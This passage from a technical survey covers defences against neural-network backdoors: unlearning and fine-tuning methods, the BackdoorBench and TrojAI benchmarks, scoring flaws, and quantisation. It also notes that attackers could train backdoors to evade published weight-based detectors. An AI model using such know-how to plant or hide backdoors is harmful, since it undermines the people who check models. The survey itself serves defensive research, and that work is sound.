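$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

I-BAU's inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that raises the loss most when added to all $n$ clean images at once. The outer problem is to adjust the weights $\theta$ to lower that loss. Training against evasion attacks uses a similar formula but gives each image its own perturbation. I-BAU uses a single perturbation because many triggers are the same for every image.

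I-BAU looks for any perturbation that makes the network misclassify inputs, instead of searching class by class as Neural Cleanse does. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the target class or how many target classes there are.

The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate, finding the worst $\delta$ for the current weights and then updating the weights with $\delta$ held fixed. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times, and the ASR fell erratically and varied widely between runs. Holding $\delta$ fixed is justified if the search has found the exact maximum (and the loss has a convenient shape), but in practice the search stops early. I-BAU therefore also takes into account how $\delta$ would change with the weights. Writing $\delta(\theta)$ for the perturbation found at weights $\theta$, the full gradient is

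$$\nabla_\theta H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big)=\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta},\qquad \frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial\delta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}$$

This is the implicit hypergradient. The formula for $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ comes from the implicit function theorem, which gives how fast an equation's solution changes as the equation changes.

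A made-up case with one weight and one pixel illustrates the correction. Let $H=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ and $\theta=2$. The worst perturbation is $\delta=2$, and the true gradient of the worst-case loss is 2. If the search stops early, at $\delta=1.2$, the gradient with $\delta$ held fixed is $\partial H/\partial\theta=\delta=1.2$, which is too small. The second term is $1\times(2-1.2)=0.8$, and adding it gives exactly 2. For a real network the correction is only approximate, and I-BAU estimates it with a few rounds of an iterative solver.

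On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of seven triggers from at least 98% to between 3.42% and 18.30%, and lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 3 points. For a backdoor that makes the model label each class as the next, it cut the ASR from 85.02% to 10.46%, while Neural Cleanse reduced it only to 82.88%. With only 100 clean images, the ASR for one trigger fell from 99.96% to 4.00%, but accuracy dropped from 84.92% to 76.9%. I-BAU took about 7 seconds on average to take effect, compared with 385 for Neural Cleanse. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, Zeng and colleagues took I-BAU's figures at the point where its accuracy had fallen to the level of the most effective competitor, which makes the comparison fair but gives a defender no rule for when to stop.

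Zhu and colleagues confirmed that attack success rates are low for I-BAU on CIFAR-10, averaging 5.73%. On Tiny ImageNet the average was 60.54%, and they suspect that larger images make the inner search harder.

### Mistakes that two networks share: SAU

The triggers of WaNet and Input-Aware change from image to image, so a single added pattern doesn't describe them well. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives each image its own perturbation. Training a network to resist every such perturbation lowers its accuracy, and most of them are unrelated to the backdoor, so the method concentrates on those that might be related.

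Their method, SAU, keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored network beside the one under repair. Suppose a triggered truck still makes the repaired network answer "bird". The frozen copy also answers "bird", because it has the backdoor. Any part of the backdoor that survives is therefore a mistake that both networks make in the same way. Wei and colleagues proved that these shared mistakes, together with any mistakes on images that resisted the trigger from the start, set an upper limit on the ASR, as long as the trigger is no larger than the perturbations that the defender considers. SAU repeats two steps:

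1. For each clean image, search for a perturbation that makes both networks give the same wrong answer.
2. Update the network under repair so that it stays accurate on clean images and stops agreeing with the frozen copy on the perturbed ones.

If the frozen copy puts a perturbed image in the wrong class $\tilde y$, the second step adds the loss

$$-\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}\big)$$

where $p_{\tilde y}$ is the probability that the network under repair gives the same class. The loss is 2.3 when this probability is 0.9 and 0.1 when it is 0.1. It makes "bird" less likely without specifying that the answer should be "truck". This may be why SAU reduced the ASR of Blended on CIFAR-10 from 99.92% to 6.14%, but the network classified only 64.89% of the triggered images correctly. It put the other 29% in some third class.

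After SAU, the attack success rate was 1.53% for BadNets and 1.27% for Input-Aware. SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. It searched for perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. WaNet's largest pixel change averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 but 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, so the Tiny ImageNet trigger was outside the range SAU searched.

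### Perturbing the large weights: FT-SAM

Zhu and colleagues' method, FT-SAM, does not need to search for a trigger. Across ten attacks, they found that neurons with large weights also tended to have a high trigger-activated change (TAC). They suggest that large weights let the trigger's features override those of the object. CLP prunes channels for a similar reason, but FT-SAM retrains them.

It builds on sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training technique that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. Each update has two steps:

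$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T^2\,\nabla\mathcal L(w)}{\lVert T\,\nabla\mathcal L(w)\rVert_2},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(w+\epsilon)$$

The first step finds the perturbation $\epsilon$ of the weights $w$ that raises the loss on clean images fastest. The parameter $\rho$ sets the size of the perturbation, and $T$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, so that larger weights move further. The second step computes the gradient at the perturbed weights and uses it to update the original weights, with learning rate $\eta$.

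If two weights, 2.0 and 0.2, both have a gradient of 0.001 and $\rho=0.5$, the perturbation moves the large weight by 1.0, to 3.0, and the small one by only 0.01, to 0.21. If both gradients were a hundred times smaller, the perturbation would be the same, because the formula divides by their length. The problem with plain fine-tuning is that the clean images give almost no gradient at the original weights. The perturbation avoids this because the images can give a substantial gradient after the large weights have moved.

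With 2,500 clean images on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR of ten attacks from 95.71% to 2.47%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 38.81%. With 500 clean images, no ASR was above 5%. On Tiny ImageNet the average fell to 1.16%, but clean accuracy dropped by about 4 points. FT-SAM shrank the neurons' weights overall and changed those of the largest neurons most. It can also be used after pruning. After ANP, for example, it reduced the ASR of Blended from 57.38% to 2.57%.

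### Moving the final layer away from its old weights: FST

Min and colleagues concluded that a repair has to change the network's features when the poisoning rate is low. They tested several ways of retraining against four attacks, at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%. The table gives averages in per cent.

| What the defender retrains | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.68 | 89.94 |
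| The final layer only | 94.35 | 90.91 |
| The whole network | 92.61 | 74.36 |
| The whole network, after setting the final layer to random weights | 93.64 | 52.60 |
| Everything except the final layer, which keeps random weights | 91.81 | 15.11 |

A fixed random final layer forces the rest of the network to rearrange its features until they fit, and this breaks most of the backdoor. It also costs almost 3 points of accuracy. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) aims for the same effect while still training the final layer. It starts that layer from random weights and solves

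$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_{\phi,w}(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\langle w,\,w_0\rangle\qquad\text{with } \lVert w\rVert_2=\lVert w_0\rVert_2$$

where $w_0$ holds the final layer's original weights, $w$ its new ones and $\phi$ the weights of all earlier layers. Because both sets of final weights have the same length, the inner product $\langle w,w_0\rangle$ depends only on the angle between them. It is lowest when they point in opposite directions. Without the fixed length, training could lower the penalty simply by making $w$ larger and larger.

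With ten passes over 1,000 clean images, FST reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.52% over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate. The highest remaining ASR was 3.07%, for Blended at a 5% poisoning rate, and clean accuracy fell by about 1 point. Min and colleagues counted Adap-Blend as an adaptive attack on FST, and FST reduced the attack's ASR from 83.03% to 1.37%. But Adap-Blend is again a fixed attack, and an attacker who knew about FST could train a backdoor to survive a new final layer.

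*Distance-Driven Detoxification* moves a chosen layer's weights as far as possible from their old values while keeping the loss on clean images below a threshold. The paper treats FST as a special case of this method. Applied to the final layer, the method left an ASR of at most 1.31% for six attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Inversion followed by unlearning: BTI-DBF

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, returned to recovering the trigger. Instead of looking for the backdoor directly, they first identify the features that ordinary predictions need, which a defender can do with clean images, and assume that the backdoor uses the rest. Their method, BTI-DBF, has three steps:

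1. **Separate the features.** Learn a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, such that the network classifies clean images correctly using only the features that $m$ keeps, and wrongly using only those that it removes.
2. **Recover the trigger.** Train a second network $G$ that alters each image slightly, so that the kept features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. If $S(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, this means solving

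$$\min_G\ \sum_x \big\lVert (S(x)-S(G(x)))\odot m\big\rVert-\big\lVert (S(x)-S(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\rVert$$

   with a limit on how far $G(x)$ may differ from $x$.

3. **Unlearn it.** Fine-tune the backdoored network on the clean images and their altered versions, all with their true labels, and with an extra loss that keeps each pair's features close together.

The defender can alternate between the last two steps, updating $G$ as the network changes. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the designers reported an ASR within 5% for BadNets and WaNet and an accuracy loss of less than 3%.

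Unlearning is weak because the search can recover the wrong trigger. *REFINE* (2025) ran the search on two CIFAR-10 networks and found a pattern close to the real trigger for BadNets, but a very different one for Blended. Unlearning with the wrong pattern teaches the network to ignore that pattern, but the real trigger still never appears in training, which is also the problem with plain fine-tuning.

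*BAN* (2024) traces some failures to the first step. Nothing in that step limits the size of the mask, so training tends to push all its values to 1. With $m=1$ everywhere, the second term in the second step's formula disappears, and the best $G$ leaves every image unchanged. The third step would then amount to fine-tuning on two copies of the clean set. *BAN* proposes a modified first step that avoids this.

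### How the ranking changes between attacks

Xu and Koffas tested four of these methods on the same CIFAR-10 networks they used to test fine-pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP. BTI-DBF used 2,500 clean images, and the others used 500 each. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | I-BAU | FT-SAM | FST | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 76.02 | 2.84 | 13.10 | 13.12 |
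| Blended | 100 | 8.84 | 1.73 | 100 | 100 |
| WaNet | 99.37 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 4.89 |
| Input-Aware | 97.10 | 15.68 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 1.59 |
| Label-Consistent | 100 | 5.11 | 1.91 | 13.11 | 4.37 |
| Narcissus | 99.64 | 51.74 | 23.98 | 54.22 | 98.11 |
| AdvDoor | 100 | 16.99 | 1.23 | 99.99 | 100 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.67 | 37.31 | 22.40 | 1.19 | 7.09 |
| DFBA | 100 | 100 | 5.24 | 57.62 | 100 |

FT-SAM was the most reliable method. It left an ASR below 25% for every attack and reduced clean accuracy by at most 3 points in these tests, while I-BAU reduced it by more than 8 in one case. But the best method depends on the attack. On Blended, FT-SAM left an ASR of 1.73% and FST had no effect. On Adap-Blend, a modified version of the same attack, FST left an ASR of 1.19% and FT-SAM left 22.40%. I-BAU worked well against Blended but mostly failed against BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in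 the table.

Results for a single attack also vary between papers. The next table gives the ASR of Blended on CIFAR-10, in per cent. An asterisk marks a test by the method's own designers.

| Who ran the test | Clean images | NAD | I-BAU | FT-SAM | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2,500 | 4.04* | – | – | – |
| Zeng and colleagues | 5,000 | 13.02 | 12.96* | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,500 | 55.04 | 6.00 | 4.91* | – |
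| Wei and colleagues | 2,500 | 97.69 | 13.99 | – | – |
| Min and colleagues | 1,000 | – | 43.51 | 40.80 (simplified version) | 3.07* |
| Xu and Koffas | 500 | – | 8.84 | 1.73 | 100 |

NAD and FST did far worse in some later tests than in their designers' tests, while I-BAU and FT-SAM did slightly better in the most recent one. The tests differ in poisoning rate, network design and number of clean images, and sometimes in the attack itself. According to *Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Zhu and colleagues used an overlay with a strength of 0.1, while BackdoorBench's default is 0.2, which is harder to remove. Results can differ even when the network design, poisoning rate and share of clean data are the same. For example, for I-BAU on Input-Aware, Zhu and colleagues report an ASR of 8.92% and Wei and colleagues report 63.36%.

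FT-SAM's lead on CIFAR-10 did not fully carry over to larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Xu and Koffas found that FT-SAM left an ASR below 3% for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Input-Aware, but 98.90% for AdvDoor and 83.37% for Narcissus. I-BAU did better on those two, with 61.31% and 56.19%, and worse on the other four. The triggers of AdvDoor and Narcissus resemble the target class, so the backdoor may not need unusually large weights. The settings may also have contributed, since Zhu and colleagues used a perturbation four times as large on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

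These methods don't depend on convolutional channels, so a defender can also use them on vision transformers. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* tested three of them on a transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, with 10% of the training data as the clean set. The ASR of the Blended attack fell from 99.93% to 18.56% with plain fine-tuning, to 12.35% with FT-SAM and to 6.52% with SAU. FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and SAU lowered it by almost 8 points.

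## Shared benchmarks and what their scores measure, from 2020

A shared benchmark fixes the networks, poisoning rates and clean set that each research group would otherwise choose for itself, so that their scores can be compared. The US government's TrojAI programme began testing backdoor detectors under common conditions in 2020. BackdoorBench, released in 2022, provides a public collection of attacks and defences for image classifiers.

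### BackdoorBench

In the first version, Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks against nine defences. They picked methods that were either classics or recent work from leading venues, and left out any that were hard to reproduce because they had too many steps or settings. The extended version of 2024 has code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and its main results pair 12 of the attacks with 16 of the defences under these conditions:

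| Condition | Choices |
|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German road signs (43 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
| Networks | Three convolutional networks (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
| Poisoning rates | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% |
| Clean set | 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10 |
| Published results | 11,492 pairs of attack and defence |

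Every combination of these would give 15,360 pairs, so the results cover about three quarters of them. Some gaps are probably unavoidable. For example, ANP works on batch normalisation layers, which the transformer doesn't have.

Wu and colleagues found that most defences did well against BadNets, but Blended, another attack from 2017, remained hard for most of them to counter on all four datasets. Most defences did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images. Restoring the correct label was also harder when there were more classes.

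A higher poisoning rate didn't always help the attacker. After fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse, the ASR typically rose with the poisoning rate up to a point and then fell sharply. With ABL the change could be abrupt. When it was tested against the Label-Consistent attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 images it isolated were poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, but all of them were at 10%. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so an attack that alters only birds has altered every bird at 10%. The network is then never trained on an unaltered bird, which probably makes this backdoor unusually easy to remove. Consistent with this, the backdoored network classified 99% of the clean set correctly at 5% but only 92% at 10%, so fine-tuning had more errors to correct.

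### One score for each defence

To compare defences by a single number, Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which Zhu and colleagues introduced together with FT-SAM:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy that the defence causes, as fractions. Suppose a defence lowers a backdoored network's ASR from 99% to 2% and its clean accuracy from 93% to 91%. The drops are 0.97 and 0.02, so the rating is (0.97 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.975.

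A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so a rating of 0.6 or 0.7 is less impressive than it looks. The formula also gives equal weight to a point of ASR and a point of clean accuracy. A defence that ruins the network, so that it answers "cat" to every picture, leaves an ASR of 0% and a clean accuracy of 10%. It scores 0.58, which is higher than the score for doing nothing.

The two maximum functions set negative drops to zero. If a defence raises clean accuracy from 90% to 93%, this counts as no change in the rating. This matters because such gains were common for some attacks, although a repair wouldn't be expected to make a network better at its ordinary task.

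Wu and colleagues add a second score, the robust improvement rate, which uses the rise in robust accuracy (the share of triggered images that the model gives their true label) instead of the fall in ASR.

### What a public roster rewards

Anyone can download BackdoorBench's poisoned data and backdoored networks, which makes results easy to reproduce but also lets designers tune a new defence on the same networks used to score it. Tuning can matter a great deal, because ANP, CLP and NAD are all sensitive to their settings. Wu and colleagues found, for instance, that NAD ruins clean accuracy if its distillation term is weighted too heavily and fails against Blended if the term is weighted too lightly. A designer who tries settings until all 12 attacks fail has partly fitted the defence to those attacks. The older defences in the same comparison usually keep their default settings, which gives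 the new defence an advantage.

The attacks stay as they were first published, so they are all fixed attacks for any newer defence. The reproducibility rule may narrow the choice further, because Wu and colleagues excluded methods for having several steps and many settings, as attacks tailored to one defence often do. A high score against these attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence would withstand an adaptive attacker.

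When Wu and colleagues repeated an attack with a different random choice of images to poison, its success often varied widely, especially at low poisoning rates. The public leaderboard has only one training run for each combination, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

### TrojAI: test models that teams could not see

A hidden test makes such tuning harder. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded several teams to develop backdoor detectors, and NIST ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a buyer who receives a finished model from outside and has to decide whether to trust it.

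Each round covered one task and used a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors. NIST divided most collections into three parts:

- **Training models.** NIST published these with their answers, so that teams could develop and calibrate their detectors.
- **Test models.** These stayed on NIST's machines. Teams sent in their software, which ran there without an internet connection, and received a score.
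- **Holdout models.** These also stayed hidden, and NIST used them to check whether a detector had become too closely fitted to the test models.

The holdout models were necessary because teams could submit about every 12 hours. A team could gradually fit its detector to test models it had never seen by keeping only the changes that raised its score. NIST also ran each official submission on the published training models, since a detector that does much better on them than on the test models has learned peculiarities of the training collection.

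The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 image classifiers for training, 100 for testing and 100 held out. Later rounds moved on to object detection, text, game-playing agents, malware analysis and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The testers built 19,264 models in all. They published fewer training models as the programme went on, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because a real defender rarely has hundreds of labelled models.

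Teams adapted to the scoring even though the models were hidden. Detectors had to report a probability that a model had a backdoor, and the first metric was cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. At 0.999 the penalty rises to 6.9, although the verdict is equally wrong. Teams therefore spent much of their time calibrating their probabilities and clipping extreme values. NIST later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

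### Detecting a backdoor from the weights

One family of detectors in TrojAI examined a model's weights without running the model. A team from the International Computer Science Institute computed summary statistics of the weights, such as their mean, spread, extreme values and singular values, and trained an ordinary classifier on them to tell backdoored models from clean ones. A simpler method put all of a model's weights in one long list and trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient and adds up the results.

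The table shows the AUC of both methods in four rounds and the best competing result that Reese and colleagues list alongside the linear classifier.

| Task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

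Both methods were fast and nearly perfect on some tasks, but the linear classifier was no better than guessing on object detectors. Weight statistics also became less reliable as models grew. A large model has spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few noticeable ones. Larger models also produce more statistics, and a classifier trained on many statistics from few models overfits easily.

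The way NIST made the models also affected these results. If all the models in a round start from the same pretrained network, a detector can subtract that network's weights and look for anything odd in what remains. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection significantly easier, so NIST trained models from scratch where it could. NIST fine-tuned all the language models from existing ones because training them from scratch was too expensive.

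Linear classifiers have difficulty with models trained from scratch, because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the order of a network's weights but not its behaviour. Sorting the weights within each layer removes much of this arbitrary variation. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers from another competition, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on vision transformers for road signs. But on ResNets from one TrojAI round, sorting lowered the AUC from a perfect 1.0 to 0.80. Whether sorting helps depends on how the model was trained, which a buyer may not know.

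A team from the University of California, San Diego looked only at the final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. In most networks the features that enter this layer are never negative. If a trigger works on any image, the target class has to accept a much wider range of features than the others, and positive weights build up in its row. The detector adds up each row and uses Dixon's Q-test to see whether the largest sum is an outlier:

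$$Q = \frac{s_{(1)} - s_{(2)}}{s_{(1)} - s_{(K)}}$$

Here $s_{(1)}$ is the largest row sum, $s_{(2)}$ the second largest and $s_{(K)}$ the smallest. In a hypothetical network with ten classes, the sum for "bird" is 3.4 and the others lie between 1.0 and 1.6. Then $Q$ is 1.8 / 2.4, or 0.75, which is suspiciously high. If the attacker plants a second backdoor that gives "cat" a sum of 3.3, $Q$ drops to 0.04, because the test is designed to detect a single outlier. Row sums also vary naturally between network designs and datasets, so choosing a good threshold requires a set of networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

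All these methods can flag a model as suspicious, but they don't find a trigger that would confirm it. Trigger inversion, which began with Neural Cleanse, can find one, though it takes far more computation. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew larger. But ordinary models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass, and these "natural" backdoors can set off an inversion-based detector even though nobody planted them. Detectors also didn't transfer well between tasks. A method that worked on images needed substantial changes to work on text.

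### Repair in TrojAI

TrojAI added rounds on repair in 2024. Submissions received a model without being told whether it had a backdoor, and returned an altered version. NIST scored the result with a measure called Fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

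This score multiplies the two parts, whereas DER subtracts one from the other, so a repair has to do well on both to score well. The next table shows both scores for the invented network from before, which has an ASR of 99% and a clean accuracy of 93%.

| Outcome | ASR after | Clean accuracy after | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good repair | 2% | 91% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Half the backdoor removed | 50% | 93% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
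| Network ruined | 0% | 10% | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Nothing done | 99% | 93% | 0.50 | 0 |

Both scores rank the good repair first, but Fidelity puts the ruined network close to the bottom of its scale, where it belongs.

For language models, NIST replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Reese and colleagues reproduce a seven-entry leaderboard from the October 2024 round, where the best entry had a Fidelity of only 0.52. An entry with the same name as the sample code NIST gives teams came third, with 0.45. The two lowest entries had reduced the models' MMLU scores to about 25% and 23%, roughly what guessing would score on four-option questions.

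Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem. The repairs in the programme could weaken a backdoor, but a defender could not be certain that it was completely gone.

Hidden models solve part of the problem with a public roster, because teams can't tune on them directly and a detector has to work without its designers' help. But the testers built each round's backdoors before any team submitted a detector for that round, and didn't change them in response to submissions. Although the rounds were meant to become harder, nobody trained a backdoor to evade a team's finished detector. A supply-chain attacker could do this against any published detector, for example by penalising unusual weight statistics during training. The final report warns that attackers can shape weight patterns to avoid detection, so a high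 AUC in TrojAI only shows how well a detector works against attackers who haven't tried to evade it.

### What a repair costs a clean model

Both benchmarks count lost accuracy against a defence, but a backdoored network may lose accuracy because removing the backdoor damaged useful features, or because the defence damages any network it is applied to. Xu and colleagues separate these causes with a method called TARE, which runs the same defence on a twin network trained with the same code, schedule and random seed but almost no poisoned data. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twin typically has ten poisoned images among 50,000, and it counts as clean only if its ASR stays below 5%. The accuracy that the twin loses to the defence is called the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts.

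The next table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points for BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. A negative number is a gain. Xu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 11 random seeds.

| Defence | Loss on the backdoored network | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
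| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Fine-tuning barely lowers a clean network's accuracy. Fine-pruning, SAU and I-BAU lower the clean twin's accuracy more than the backdoored network's, partly because the twin starts about 2 points higher and so can lose more. Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if its detector flags the network as backdoored, which it did for 5 of the 11 clean twins.

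ABL, a special case, destroyed 41 of 50 twins across seven attacks because it unlearns genuine images when there is hardly any poison to isolate. Using it is therefore very risky when the training data may or may not be poisoned.

The right-hand column matters most to a defender who repairs every model as a precaution. If one model in 20 has a backdoor, the average loss from SAU is 0.95 × 2.70 + 0.05 × 1.39, or 2.63 points, nearly twice the 1.39 points a leaderboard would show.

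### A learning rate that never falls

The twins also exposed a flaw in BackdoorBench's own networks. Training normally lowers the learning rate towards the end so that the weights can settle, and for most attacks BackdoorBench does this gradually over 100 passes. But for WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP, three of the 16 attacks that Xu and colleagues count, the configuration file is set to first lower the rate at pass 100, when training is already over. BackdoorBench kept the schedule from these attacks' original code, which trains for 600 to 1,000 passes, without adjusting it for its own shorter runs.

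These three networks are therefore undertrained, and they have the lowest clean accuracy in 30 of 31 comparisons on the public CIFAR leaderboards at poisoning rates of 5% or less. Fine-tuning in effect finishes their training and raises their accuracy, so removing the backdoor seems to improve accuracy.

To confirm the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table gives the never-poisoned twins' average loss, in percentage points, over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

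| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Loss from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (original setting) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falls gradually | 94.18% | 0.78 |
| BadNets | Falls gradually (original setting) | 93.71% | 0.50 |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

Editing the schedule turned an apparent gain into a loss for WaNet and a loss into an apparent gain for BadNets. In 131 of 132 runs, whether the result was a gain or a loss depended on the schedule, not the attack. The twins had no backdoor, so removing one could not explain any of the gain.

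The schedule seems to affect removal as well. With the gradual schedule, the three defences lowered the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less in all 33 runs, but without it they did so in only 15. Although the experiment was not mainly meant to test this, the result suggests that a training detail can decide whether a defence appears to work.

DER hides the problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero. Xu and colleagues calculated the ratings for five defences from the public leaderboard. The formula counted a gain as zero in 13 of the 15 results for the undertrained networks, and in none of the 25 results for five attacks with normally trained networks.

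Xu and colleagues then read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found two whose claim to preserve accuracy depends on the undertrained networks. One of these reports that its defence, CGD, improves clean accuracy on WaNet by 3.4%. When they ran CGD's code on a matching network that had never been poisoned, accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the original training schedule and fell by 0.41 with the corrected one. The first BackdoorBench paper had disclosed the schedules for WaNet and Input-Aware. A defender who received an undertrained network would improve its accuracy by fine-tuning it, but the improvement would be unrelated to the backdoor.

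The correction does not change how defences rank against a given attack. They all start from the same network, so measuring accuracy from a different starting point shifts their scores equally. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the ratings with a normally trained twin as the reference, none of the 28 pairs of defences changed order. The correction does affect comparisons between attacks, and any claim that a defence does not reduce accuracy.

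TARE also can't determine how much of a loss is due to removal. Poisoning lowers a network's accuracy before any defence acts, and different ways of accounting for this give different answers. For SAU and I-BAU, even the sign of the loss attributed to removal depends on the method used. The experiments used only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a few convolutional networks. At a poisoning rate of 1%, most of the backdoors failed to form, so that part of the experiment produced no usable result.

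Building a twin requires knowing which images are poisoned, so twins are suited to testing defences rather than using them. If a defence behaves consistently, any clean network trained the same way can replace the twin. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and SAU, the average error from this substitution was 0.12 to 0.68 points. For ANP, Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and ABL, it was 1.58 to 6.79 points, too large for a single substitute to be useful.

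### Compressed models

Benchmarks usually score networks whose weights are 32-bit numbers, but companies often compress a model before using it, to save memory and time. INT8 quantisation does this by rounding each weight to one of 256 values. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether defences still detect a backdoor after quantisation. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one on road signs, both with a BadNets backdoor, and ran five defences on each: Neural Cleanse, activation clustering, spectral signatures, fine-pruning and STRIP, which blends an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. They used fine-pruning only as a detector, flagging a network if more than 0.1% of its neurons were inactive on clean images.

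After INT8 quantisation, all five defences missed both backdoors, which still had an ASR above 99%. Four of the five had already missed both at full precision, so quantisation changed two of the ten results, both from Neural Cleanse.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered for the target class at full precision had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1 across classes and a median absolute deviation of 15.4. This gives an anomaly index of 2.9, above the usual threshold of 2. After INT8 quantisation, the recovered trigger for every class had a size of exactly 27.9, so Neural Cleanse had no outlier to detect.

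Pandey and Ye think that rounding the weights creates flat regions where the gradients give the search no direction. Their INT4 test casts doubt on this. INT4 allows only 16 values, far fewer than INT8, yet the recovered trigger sizes still differed between classes, and Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor on road signs. They simulated INT4 with ordinary floating-point calculations, whereas the INT8 models ran on special integer routines, which probably passed no usable gradients back to the image. If so, a defender could convert the INT8 weights back to floating-point numbers and run the search on those.

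Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in the INT4 model on CIFAR-10, but this result is hard to interpret. Compression had already reduced the model's clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%, so few people would use it.

The experiment used one attack, one network design and one backdoored model per dataset, so it can't establish that quantisation defeats backdoor defences in general. Pandey and Ye didn't report false alarms on clean models, and they didn't test whether pruning or fine-tuning still removes a backdoor from a compressed network. Their advice to run detection before compressing a model is sensible, but someone who receives only the compressed version can't follow it.

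## What can be proved about detection and removal, from 2020

A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has designed yet, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas experiments cover only the attacks that someone has tried. Since 2020, researchers have proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors and that certain defences work against any attacker who stays within set limits.

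### A backdoor that needs a signature

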